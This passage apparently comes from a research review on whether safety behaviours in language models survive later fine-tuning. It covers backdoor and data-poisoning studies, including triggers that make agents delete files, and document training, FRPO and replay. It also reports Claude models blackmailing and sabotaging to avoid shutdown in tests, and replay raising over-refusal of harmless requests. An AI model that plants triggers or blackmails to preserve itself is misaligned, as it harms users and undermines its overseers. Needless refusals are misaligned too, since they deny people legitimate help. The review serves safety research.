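S stands for training on safety only, H for training on helpfulness only, and S,H for safety followed by helpfulness. A persistence of 1 means the helpfulness stage did not reduce safety, and 0 means the model ended up no safer than if it had never had the safety stage. If S scores 2.5, H scores 1.3 and S,H scores 2.3, persistence is (2.3 − 1.3)/(2.5 − 1.3), or about 83%. The baseline is H rather than the original model because the original model's score reflects whatever its developer happened to do.

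On average, 84% of the safety gain remained after later helpfulness training. This average was the same at both settings Plaut tried for how far DPO may move a model, with 95% confidence intervals of 79% to 90% and 76% to 94%. Individual models ranged from 64% to 105%, and the values above 100% may be noise. In the reverse order, an average of only 11% and 4% of the helpfulness gain remained after later safety training at the two settings. Ung and colleagues had found the opposite asymmetry, in which the safety tasks suffered from being learned first.

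Plaut suggests that safe and helpful behavior overlap in agents, so a model trained for safety may already be close to a local optimum for helpfulness, leaving the second stage little to change. Plaut doesn't test this explanation or rule out that the helpfulness training was simply weak. The penalty for moving away from the starting model can't fully explain the small change, because the first stage had the same penalty and changed the models far more.

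The way Plaut built the training pairs suggests another reason. Both stages used the same 72 tasks, so the later data included many situations that call for caution. But a pair entered the helpfulness data only if the two attempts' helpfulness scores differed by at least 2 points. In Plaut's table of typical scores, an agent that notices missing information and offers the user clear options gets 2 for helpfulness, and one that completes the task unsafely gets 3, so that pair would have been left out. An outright refusal scores 0, so pairs that favored acting over refusing would have qualified. The second stage probably taught the models not to refuse or get stuck, and seldom taught them to act when they should ask.

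Plaut also found that safety and helpfulness scores were almost unrelated across the attempts in the training data. But after training, the two scores moved in opposite directions, and no version of the four models became both very safe and very helpful. The study covers one benchmark and one training method with low-rank adapters. Its later stage included the risky situations, so it can't show what happens to caution that goes unused in later training.

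### Behaviors tied to a planted trigger

A backdoor is a behavior that researchers or attackers attach to a marker, such as an unusual string of text, so that the model acts normally until the marker appears. Later training data usually doesn't contain the marker, so a backdoor is the closest available test of what happens to a behavior that goes unused for a whole stage. The comparison is imperfect because a fixed string is easier to recognize than a dangerous situation, and because most of these experiments plant behaviors that nobody would want to keep.

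In the best-known early results, planted behaviors survived later training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained Claude models to behave harmfully when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The behavior persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behavior and penalizes it. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reported that behavior planted by poisoning only 0.1% of the pretraining data could survive both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The finished models produced gibberish up to 100% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger.

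A replication of the Hubinger experiment gave less consistent results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes five Llama models, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, that repeated a hostile phrase whenever the trigger appeared. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behavior from one model and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers in pirate speech completely or mostly removed it from four of the five. Ordinary helpful answers were enough to remove the behavior from three models built by other researchers.

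But the pirate training seems to have only suppressed the behavior. When the experimenters trained the models to speak normally again, the hostile phrase came back. In some other runs, the phrase disappeared early in the later training and reappeared as that training continued. A developer who tests only one checkpoint could therefore conclude that a behavior is lost when further training would bring it back. Nobody has shown that useful safety behaviors return in this way, and a developer could hardly count on it.

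Decay can also be slow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German at a trigger, then continued pretraining it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The behavior started at nearly 100% in every version and weakened gradually, at different speeds. In one version it weakened faster than in another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. A single early measurement is therefore not a reliable way to tell which behaviors will last longest.

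*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that DPO on clean data completely deactivated a trigger planted during supervised fine-tuning, which had made models comply with harmful requests. This happened in models of three sizes, and scores for responses with and without the trigger became indistinguishable. The clean data, taken from a collection of human preferences about harmless behavior, never contained the trigger, but it covered much the same kind of request and favored the safer answer.

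Only one of these experiments planted a behavior that a developer would want. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained four models to refuse harmful requests when a marker appears in the system prompt and to respond as before when it doesn't. They planted three other behaviors the same way: a speaking style, a statement of the model's identity, and access to restricted answers. The refusals appeared every time the marker was present and at most 2% of the time without it.

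Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on new data. The planted behaviors often survived training on Dolly, the general instruction dataset that had weakened ordinary refusals in 2023. Training on code was more likely to weaken them, and in some models the refusals weakened more easily than the other behaviors. When a behavior weakened, the marker stopped triggering it. A refusal tied to a trigger can therefore survive a training stage that never uses it, depending on the model and the later data.

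Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied versions of an 8-billion-parameter model with a planted behavior: they took a harmful action, such as deleting files, when they met a trigger. Training the agents to respond to a second trigger with a different action erased the first behavior about 56% of the time. In the remaining cases, the first behavior survived fully or partly, or its trigger began to set off the second action instead. When both triggers were of the same kind, such as two place names or two languages, the first behavior never survived intact.

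### What the losses have in common

Whether a behavior lasted seems to depend less on whether its trigger situation appeared in the later data than on which responses that data favored:

| Experiment | Trigger situation in the later data | Response the later data favors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Absent | Completing harmless tasks | Refusals weaker in all 12 sequences |
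| Qi and colleagues, ten obedience examples | Absent | Agreeing to every instruction | Refusals nearly gone |
| Plaut | Present throughout | Helpful attempts, seldom at the expense of asking | 84% of the safety gain kept |
| Li and colleagues | Marker absent | Ordinary answers or code | Often kept after instruction data, sometimes weaker after code |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Marker absent, similar requests present | The opposite of the planted behavior | Deactivated |
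| Huang and colleagues | A different marker | A different action | About 56% erased |

Overlap between the situation where a behavior was learned and the later training data can help or harm that behavior. On ToolEmu, both stages used the same training tasks, and caution survived, apparently because the later stage rarely rewarded incautious actions. In Huang and colleagues' work, similar triggers called for different actions, and the later action displaced the earlier one each time. Behaviors can also be damaged when there is little overlap. Training on code did more damage to the behaviors that Li and colleagues planted than training on general instructions did, even though code has less in common with a chat refusal.

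Conflict with the later data explains more of the results if indirect conflict counts. Harmless fine-tuning data contains no harmful requests, but nearly every example starts by doing what the user asked, which trains a habit that competes with refusal. This fits what Guo and colleagues saw inside damaged models, where the tendency to refuse was still present but a stronger tendency to answer outweighed it. The ten obedience examples would then apply the same pressure in a more concentrated form. Pirate training also fits this explanation, since it changed how the models answered everything, including prompts that contained the trigger.

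If this is right, the risk to a rare behavior depends on which habits a later training stage builds. Training on algebra problems would pose little danger to an agent's habit of asking before it deletes something. Training on thousands of coding tasks that reward finishing without a pause would pose more, even if none of the tasks involves deletion. No experiment has yet compared the two.

The strength of the original learning also matters, but test scores measure it poorly. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on general web text, then text about music, then text about chemistry. In some runs, they mixed part of the music data into the first stage. Every model trained on music until it stopped improving, and all reached nearly the same loss. After the chemistry stage, the models trained on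 more of the music data in the first stage had forgotten less of it. The study tested general skills rather than safety, in models with at most a billion parameters, but it shows that two checkpoints with equal scores can differ in how much they retain after further training. Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that a behavior will last, as the rapid loss of refusals in Guo and colleagues' models showed.

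More initial training usually helps. In the replication of the Hubinger experiment, checkpoints from later in initial training generally retained the behavior better. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) found a similar tendency in regularly updated image classifiers. A planted behavior included in more updates usually lasted longer once the updates stopped including it. There were exceptions, and in one training setup the behavior never survived, however many updates had included it. These results point in the same direction as Brennan and colleagues' tally model, in which each earlier exposure adds resistance, but they are far less regular.

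### Are behaviors seen less often forgotten sooner?

None of these experiments directly tested whether a safety behavior with few training examples fades before one with many, and the indirect evidence is weak.

In their 2023 fine-tuning experiments, Qi and colleagues found that training on harmless data weakened some refusals more than others. Refusals of requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently more vulnerable than the rest, in both models and with every harmless dataset they analyzed by category. They suggest that the original safety data may have covered some categories more thoroughly than others, or that the pretraining text may have been uneven, but they could not check either explanation because neither developer had published its safety data. Some refusals may also be easier to lose because the requests resemble ordinary tasks. A request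 for a campaign message, for example, looks much like any other writing task, so a small shift toward answering would affect it first.

Uneven forgetting is not enough to prove that models forget rarer safety examples more. Ung and colleagues balanced their toxicity and bias data so that every demographic group had the same number of examples, but the model still forgot more about some groups than others. In the worst case, the loss for one group was 10 points greater than the average. On the toxicity test, the loss was largest for statements about Muslims after all three later tasks. Frequency in the safety data cannot explain these differences, although frequency in pretraining might.

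Souly and colleagues provide some evidence on how rarity affects whether a model learns a behavior in the first place. They scattered documents containing a planted trigger through pretraining data and found that the number of documents determined whether models learned the behavior, while their share of the data hardly mattered. In models trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, 250 documents were enough and 100 were too few. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how well models learned a planted behavior.

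A few hundred examples can teach a response even when they make up a tiny fraction of a dataset, and large amounts of unrelated data between them don't necessarily erase it. This is mildly encouraging for rare safety behaviors. But in those runs, the examples continued until the end of training. Once they stopped, the language-switching behavior decayed at rates that varied with how the examples had been spread out. Souly and colleagues had only three such cases and declined to draw a conclusion from them.

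The effect of the number of examples is also hard to separate from the effect of their timing. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues trained every model on each piece of music data exactly once and varied only how much of it came in the first stage. Models that saw more of it early scored worse right after the second stage but retained more after the third. Since every model saw the same total, the number of examples does not explain the difference.

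A direct test would be to teach a model several comparable safety behaviors, each with a different number of examples, until all had the same refusal margin. Training the model further on data without any of the trigger situations would then show which margins shrank fastest. Li and colleagues have done much of the groundwork. To find out how many examples the behavior needs, they trained versions of their marker-bound refusals on between 10 and 200 trigger examples, and in two of the four models 10 to 20 were enough for nearly perfect activation. Fine-tuning those versions on Dolly or code would show whether the ones trained on fewer examples lose the behavior sooner.

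## Teaching the behavior early so that it lasts

Even if a model will never practice a behavior in later stages of training, its developer can choose how and when to teach it. In 2026 researchers tested describing the behavior in documents before fine-tuning, starting safety training earlier or later in pretraining, and changing the training objective so that the behavior survives later changes to the model. Most of their evidence concerns ordinary refusals, multiple-choice questions or invented rules. Anthropic's experiments come closest to testing a rare safety behavior, because they look at how a model acts in dilemmas it would hardly ever face in use.

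### How document training works

Document training continues pretraining on synthetic text about the desired behavior. Another model writes blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and short stories in which AI systems behave as the developer wants. The model being trained learns to predict these documents token by token before it goes through supervised fine-tuning on chat transcripts. Anthropic calls the method synthetic document fine-tuning, and others call it alignment midtraining.

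Teaching the behavior early is meant to change what a model falls back on when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. Kutasov and colleagues blame Claude 4's blackmail on AI characters that probably come from science fiction, where many of them behave badly. In one of their tests, about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Better training documents could improve the fallback in many situations, including ones that never come up in later training.

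Documents also seem to teach facts better than chat does. Kutasov and colleagues converted sets of documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, into questions and answers, and trained separate models on each format. The models trained on documents recalled the constitution more accurately and made up less. The suggested reason is that models get most of their knowledge from documents and learn from chat mainly how to use it, so chat answers full of unfamiliar claims may teach a model to invent things. The gap between the two formats was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

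### Anthropic's evidence that the gains last

To produce enough varied text, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude list about a hundred kinds of document, split each into subtypes, and draft several documents per subtype. A fresh copy of Claude then rewrote every draft. Training on more than 300 million tokens of this material, including some fiction, lowered the rate of blackmail in Anthropic's shutdown scenarios from over 60% to 25%. A version that emphasized stories about well-behaved AIs more heavily lowered it from 65% to 19%. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations with users.

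Demonstrations of the right action were less effective by themselves. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted a temptation much like those in the tests. Its average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included reasoning about the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of the same kind, with 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%. Training on 3 million tokens of quite different text, in which Claude advises users about the users' own ethical dilemmas, worked as well as the larger set.

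The advice data has another advantage in rare situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied on the broader methods. A good score on a test that resembles the training data is weak evidence of how a model will behave in situations that nobody thought to include.

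To find out whether the gains would last through reinforcement learning, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model:

| Constitution documents | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None | Generic chat and agent data, mostly harmless tasks such as math and coding |
| Yes | The same generic data |
| Yes | High-quality examples of harmless behavior |
| Yes | Answers to questions about the model's values and beliefs |

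All four then went through the same reinforcement learning. Afterward, training on the documents still gave an advantage over reinforcement learning alone, both in the misconduct scenarios and in a broader automated assessment of alignment.

However, this reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues picked the environments that seemed most likely to reduce misconduct, and even the generic fine-tuning data contained a few safety examples. The later stages didn't include the blackmail scenario, but they still rewarded other kinds of safe behavior. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the same gains would last through a long stage of coding tasks with no safety data. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that documents would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

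### A stress test with a fictional charter

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) examined what document training can withstand. Its models act as a dispatcher who assigns trading crews to voyages in an invented world. The dispatcher can follow either of two policies, called Coin and Charter. Coin picks the cheapest crew. Charter applies seven rules that never mention cost. Three determine which crews qualify (a crew must have enough skill, for example), and four determine which qualified crew goes first.

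The researchers trained each model on documents about dispatchers who follow one of the two policies, mixed half and half with ordinary midtraining text. Control models saw only ordinary text. After basic instruction training, the researchers fine-tuned every model on 8,192 examples of crew assignments. In the main version, the crew favored by the charter was also the lowest-priced one in every example, so the models couldn't tell from the data which policy mattered. The researchers then tested the models on cases where the two policies lead to different crews.

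With only these ambiguous examples, the documents decided the outcome. GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters, followed the charter in 90% of the test cases after reading Charter documents and in 5% after reading Coin documents. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases where the policies conflict and the answer follows one of them. These are the shares of test cases in which the model followed the charter:

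| Documents | Ambiguous examples only | 2% favor the cheapest crew | 2% favor the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, 190 million tokens | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Charter, 1 billion tokens | 89% | 17% | 94% |
| Ordinary text only | 37% | 5% | 77% |

Just 164 fine-tuning examples undid the effect of 190 million tokens of documents, and using five times as many documents hardly helped. The change was easy to overlook because the model still explained and endorsed the charter in conversation. The effect was milder in the reverse experiment, where 164 Charter examples cut the rate at which the Coin model chose the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

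The 164 contaminated examples made up only 2% of the data, but they were the only ones that showed what to do when the two policies conflict, and they all favored the same side. The other 98% fit both policies. Balanced conflicts also did damage. Most of the documents' benefit disappeared when 10% of the examples favored the charter and 10% favored the cheapest crew. It is therefore worthckecking later training data for even a few examples that reward the wrong choice, such as an agent getting full marks after deleting files without asking. Removing them may do more good than writing more documents.

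The last column of the table is more encouraging. A model that had not been trained on any documents about the charter followed it 77% of the time after training on 164 clear examples. Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, scored 85% with such examples, 75% with 190 million tokens of documents, and 91% with both. A small number of direct examples late in training can evidently achieve about as much as a very large number of documents, if the developer can foresee the situation and write examples for it.

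### Rules that later training leaves out

Another experiment by Baines and colleagues is closer to the problem of disuse. The documents covered all seven charter rules, but only five ever determined the answer in the later fine-tuning. The other two were a limit of three runs per week and a tie-break in favor of crews with more deferrals. This time, every fine-tuning example followed the charter where it conflicted with price.

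All the models learned the five practiced rules almost perfectly, with or without documents. In test cases that depended on one of the two unpracticed rules, training on Charter documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's success rate from 19% to 53%, but Gemma 3 27B's only from 26% to 37%. Document training helped with rules that later stages never practiced, but both models still broke them about half the time or more.

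Even this partial success depended on worked examples. About half of the Charter documents walked through specific assignments, and the rest discussed the rules in general terms. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked examples of the two unpracticed rules with an equal amount of general discussion, the gain shrank in both models. In another test, with the smaller Gemma 3 12B, they removed the worked examples of every rule and fine-tuned on ambiguous assignments. The full set of documents had raised charter-following from 22% to 65%, but general discussion alone raised it only to 37%.

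An experiment with Python 4, an invented programming language with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons, had a worse result. The models learned eight rules from documents, and the fine-tuning examples used four of them. As fine-tuning went on, the models followed those four rules more and the other four less, at every model size. Coding rules are not safety behaviors, but a developer would fear the same pattern in a safety behavior, where a model learns it from documents and later training on closely related tasks weakens it without ever using it.

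Reinforcement learning also changed the effect of the documents. To get a model that could reason reliably, Baines and colleagues trained the base version of Gemma 4 26B on documents and added the resulting change in weights to Google's finished chat model. After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous assignments, the Charter version followed the charter in 40% of conflicts, compared with 20% for the control. After reinforcement learning on ambiguous assignments without written reasoning, the gap was 8 points, and both versions usually picked the cheapest crew.

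When the models wrote out their reasoning, the Charter version had a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one afterwards. Its reasoning often drew on the charter, sometimes in phrases it could only have learned from the documents, but it still chose the cheaper crew. The model had therefore kept the knowledge, even where that knowledge no longer determined its choice.

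### Where the two studies disagree

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can produce good behavior in situations that no training example covers. Baines and colleagues don't think the public evidence justifies relying on this. The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions do, because the groups taught different things and used different training afterward.

The drop from 90% to 13% came from data that contradicted the documents. Anthropic's later training stages included no such data, since they either had little to do with the documents or supported them. When Baines and colleagues used later data that was only ambiguous, supervised fine-tuning preserved the effect well, which agrees with Anthropic's result.

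The reinforcement learning stages differed in a similar way. Anthropic rewarded harmless behavior, while the dispatcher task rewarded choosing the right crew, whatever the reason, and the documents had little influence under that reward. Most reinforcement learning on math and code likewise neither rewards nor penalizes safe behavior, so the dispatcher result is the more relevant warning for a stage without safety data. Baines and colleagues also cite work at OpenAI in which the effects of document training tended to disappear during reasoning training. Their own evidence on this point comes from one model and an artificial task.

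It also matters whether a rule can be worked out from general values. Someone who understands why it is wrong to harm people for one's own ends can work out that blackmail is wrong, even if nobody ever mentioned it. But nobody could work out from the rest of the charter that the crew with more deferrals goes first. The two unpracticed rules have to be remembered individually, so a poor score on them doesn't show that general values fail to carry over. Among safety behaviors, asking before an irreversible deletion follows from ordinary care, but a company's rule about which manager may approve the deletion does not. Documents about the model's character might be enough to support behaviors that follow from general values, but a developer should plan to demonstrate the more arbitrary rules directly.

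Researchers disagree about the value of demonstrations. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that explaining why an action is right did more than showing the action, while Baines and colleagues found that general description did much less than worked examples. This may be partly because Anthropic's stories show an AI character making a decision and narrate its reasons, which makes them closer to worked examples than to general discussion. The demonstrations that worked poorly for Anthropic were chat transcripts with little ethical reasoning. Both groups got their best results by combining documents with direct training on good behavior.

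Neither study shows how well document training would protect a real safety behavior through a long later stage that doesn't include it. Baines and colleagues trained most versions only once and acknowledge that leading developers may have better methods. Anthropic used its own models and data, so outsiders cannot rerun its experiments. On present evidence, document training is a useful foundation, but it doesn't justify leaving a behavior out of later stages when replay or a few new examples could keep it in.

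### When in pretraining to start

Developers can also introduce safety material during pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each, adding safety material after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. Until that point, each model was trained only on safe text. The safety material consisted of harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and, in some versions, harmful passages containing a special marker. Another model was trained only on safe text throughout.

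All the models then went through the same instruction training, which included refusals. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned them on grade-school math and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. This is again evidence about ordinary refusals.

The best starting point depended on how the model generated its responses. With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% were safest before the math training, and the one that started at about 20% was safest after it. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe at the end of pretraining, which suggests that a model needs some exposure to a danger to learn how to respond to it.

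The results were different with SafeBeam, which develops several candidate responses in parallel and repeatedly discards those most likely to lead to the harmful-content marker. SafeBeam worked best when training included the marker from the very start, probably because the model had more time to learn what the marker means. Starting early didn't noticeably harm general ability, and it slightly reduced over-refusal with ordinary sampling.

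Sam and colleagues suggest that safety lessons last longer once a model has learned some language and general knowledge, but they didn't test this. Models that started earlier also saw more safety material in total, though the amount can't explain everything, since more material did not always make a model safer. More importantly for rare behaviors, all three versions kept receiving safety material until pretraining ended, so the experiment can't show whether something taught early would survive a long gap without such material before the end of pretraining.

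### Late documents work quickly but may fade more

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested much later starting points in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They also trained some of the models on synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice, considers the harmful option and rejects it. Depending on the model, these documents appeared throughout training, only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end.

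The test questions describe a situation and offer two actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The table shows how often the models picked the harmful action, before and after supervised fine-tuning and DPO:

| When the documents appeared | Synthetic tokens | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
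| Never | None | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Midtraining only | 500 million | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Final billion tokens | 500 million | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the documents had the strongest effect when they came latest in training. After fine-tuning, the model trained on them throughout was slightly ahead, and the two models trained on them late had lost much more of their gain. Feng and colleagues saw something similar with music data, where early exposure led to a worse score at first but better retention later.

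This comparison is especially relevant to behaviors that go unpracticed, because the more than 150,000 safety examples in the later stages dealt with toxic content and dangerous requests from users, not with deception or power-seeking by the AI itself. Tice and colleagues blame this mismatch for the rise in harmful choices after fine-tuning. If they are right, safety training on one kind of danger doesn't necessarily maintain good behavior in another, and the number of safety examples in a later stage is a poor guide to which behaviors it protects.

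The evidence for starting early is still weak. The model that read documents throughout training also read eleven times as many, so the comparison doesn't isolate timing. When Tice and colleagues repeated it with models whose ordinary training text contained almost nothing about AI, the ranking changed. Those models made the harmful choice 15.6% of the time with documents throughout, 20.4% with documents in midtraining and 11.9% with documents at the end. When a system prompt told the original models to be helpful, honest and harmless, those given the earliest and latest documents made the harmful choice almost equally often (9.3% and 9.4%). Tice and colleagues trained each version only once and used no reinforcement learning.

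Most developers don't have to repeat pretraining to benefit. Adding half a billion tokens of documents at the end of pretraining more than halved the final rate of harmful choices compared with adding none, and lowered general benchmark scores by about 2 points. A developer with an existing base model could try this, fine-tune the result, and test it again before deciding whether starting earlier is worth the expense.

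The type of document had a clearer effect than the timing. When Tice and colleagues replaced the documents about high-stakes choices with fiction about admirable AI characters in other settings, in additional midtraining runs, the improvement was much smaller. This supports Baines and colleagues' emphasis on specific examples, although a model of this size may also be too small to generalize from a story. Anthropic's larger models did improve with stories that were not about the test situations.

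### Training for refusals that survive nearby changes

Another way to prepare for later training is to change what reinforcement learning optimizes. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes the reward a model earns now. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) introduces fine-tuning robust policy optimization (FRPO), which optimizes the reward the model would earn after later training had altered it.

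Nobody knows in advance what the later training will be, so FRPO prepares for the worst change of a limited size. Let π be the model in training, r the reward for a response, and Q any model that later training might produce. The objective is

max over π of { min over Q of E_Q[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) }, where KL(Q‖π) ≤ ρ on average

E_Q[r] is the average reward for responses sampled from Q. ρ is the upper limit on Q's distance from π, averaged over the training prompts. The β term is the usual penalty for moving away from the model's starting point, π_ref.

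Searching through every possible Q would be hopeless, but the inner minimum has a known solution. The worst Q shifts probability toward the responses that earn the least reward. Substituting it into the objective leaves a quantity that depends only on the current model's own responses. For each prompt, it is

−λ · log E_π[exp(−r/λ)]

A small λ gives the worst responses much more weight, and a very large λ brings back the plain average reward.

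Suppose a safe response earns a reward of 1 and a harmful one earns 0. With λ = 0.2, the two objectives score a model as follows:

| Chance of a harmful response | Average reward | FRPO score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.97 |

Once a model refuses a prompt 99% of the time, refusing more often can barely raise its score in ordinary training. Its FRPO score can still rise by 0.15 if it fails a tenth as often. In this example, that widens the refusal margin from 4.6 to 6.9, so later training has to change the model more before it complies.

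Sabbaghi and colleagues built FRPO on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. FRPO requires no more computation than GRPO. They trained Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B with each method on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, and the models reached similar safety scores with both. Then they fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, the general instruction dataset, or on grade-school math.

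The FRPO models kept refusing a larger share of harmful requests than the GRPO models did. For Mistral, the advantage was larger and held across 48 combinations of dataset, learning rate and other settings. The FRPO models' refusals still weakened, especially after math training, but more slowly than the GRPO models' did. FRPO also did better than GRPO combined with a method that seeks flat regions of the weight space, similar to the one that Guo and colleagues found partly protective.

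The FRPO version of Mistral seems to have kept its refusals without learning less from the later data. After the math training, it solved 56.2% of the problems, and the GRPO version solved 55.5%. FRPO also better preserved a skill unrelated to safety. When models trained on mathematics were then fine-tuned on code, accuracy on a standard math test fell from 73.0% to 42.3% with GRPO, but only to 64.5% with the best version of FRPO, although their coding scores were nearly equal.

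The choice of λ depends on how much change the developer expects from later training. Sabbaghi and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that divides the standard deviation of the reward by √(2ρ), where ρ is the expected change measured as KL divergence per token. In their safety training the standard deviation was about 0.07, and most of the later fine-tuning produced a divergence of 0.02 to 0.3. The rule gives a λ between 0.09 and 0.35 for that range, and 0.2 worked well in practice. Beyond a divergence of about 0.3, the models stopped being helpful at all. Preparing for large changes has a drawback, though, since GRPO kept the higher safety reward when the later change was very small.

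FRPO protects behaviors that the safety training already includes. It gives extra weight to rare bad responses, but not to rare situations, because the objective still takes an ordinary average over prompts. If one prompt in a thousand contains a harmful system prompt, that situation gets a thousandth of the weight, and if no prompt does, the situation gets no direct protection. A developer who wants to use FRPO for a rare safety behavior would have to write prompts for the trigger situation, include far more of them than real use would produce, and use a reward that scores the right response highly. Nobody has yet tested whether the method then works as well for asking before deleting something as it does for refusing in chat.

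## Replaying safety examples during later fine-tuning

Replay, which mixes earlier examples into a later training stage, works well for ordinary refusals. In most experiments, models trained with replay complied with far fewer harmful requests than models trained without it, though they often refused more harmless ones too. Nearly all the evidence from language models concerns refusals in chat, so developers who want to protect rarer behaviors have to extrapolate from it.

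Using replay takes five steps:

1. List the behaviors to protect. For each one, write down the trigger situation, the right response, and a similar situation where that response would be wrong. An agent should ask before it drops a production table, for instance, but not before it deletes a temporary file that it created itself.
2. Choose examples that reproduce the whole situation. A chat question about deleting databases gives an agent no practice at pausing in the middle of a task, so the example needs the tool definitions and the preceding steps.
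3. Decide how much of the training data the examples will make up, both in total and for each behavior.
4. Choose a loss. It determines whether the model learns the stored responses, matches the outputs of an earlier model, or does both.
5. Check the cost after the stage by measuring over-refusal and task performance along with each listed behavior.

If a 2,000-token agent transcript ends with a 40-token question to the user, the question makes up only 2% of the tokens the model learns from. Excluding the earlier steps from the loss trains the model only on the question.

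### Two ways to use a stored example

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado write the loss for fine-tuning with replay as

L = CE(f(X), Y) + β · CE(f(Xr), Yr) + α · MSE(f(Xr), Zr)

Here f(X) is the model's raw output scores on the task prompts X, and Y is the responses it should learn. CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss in supervised fine-tuning, which is low when the model gives the right response a high probability. Xr and Yr are the prompts and responses in the replay buffer. Zr is the raw scores an earlier model produced on those examples, and MSE is the average squared difference between those scores and the current model's.

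The two weights, α and β, define three methods:

| Method | β (learn the stored responses) | α (match the earlier scores) |
|---|---|---|
| Experience replay (ER) | 1 | 0 |
| Dark experience replay (DER) | 0 | 1 |
| DER++ | 1 | 1 |

Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, introduced DER and DER++ for image classifiers. Both methods train the model to match its earlier raw scores on saved examples, because converting scores to probabilities loses information. Each example's scores are saved when it enters the buffer, so they come from different points in training. Scores saved just after a sudden change in the data could be badly biased, so DER++ also trains on the correct answers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado instead computed all the scores before fine-tuning, with the original model as the teacher.

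ER and DER affect a stored behavior differently. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and its refusal margin (the refusal score minus the compliance score) on a stored harmful prompt was originally 2. ER keeps pushing the margin up, to 3, 4 and higher, although the push weakens as refusal approaches certainty. DER's loss is lowest when the scores, and therefore the margin, match their original values, so it raises a margin that has fallen to 1 but also lowers one that has risen to 3.

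### Learning the responses lowers attack success but raises over-refusal

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested the three methods on the same sequences of tasks (code, German summaries and science questions), which had weakened refusals regardless of order. They added the same 500 safety examples to the 5,000 training examples for each task. Of these safety examples, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless but suspicious-looking request with a helpful answer. All 500 came from WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset.

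The table shows attack success on HarmBench and over-refusal on the hard part of OR-Bench, averaged over three task orders:

| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| ER | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| DER | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
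| DER++ | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

ER almost eliminated harmful answers, even on Mistral, where it added caution as well as preserving what the model already had. But Mistral also began refusing two-thirds of the harmless OR-Bench requests. Llama had little room to get worse on that test, so its increase in needless refusals shows more clearly on XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming wording. Llama refused 4.8% of them before fine-tuning, 24.9% after ER, 4.5% after DER and 10.5% after DER++.

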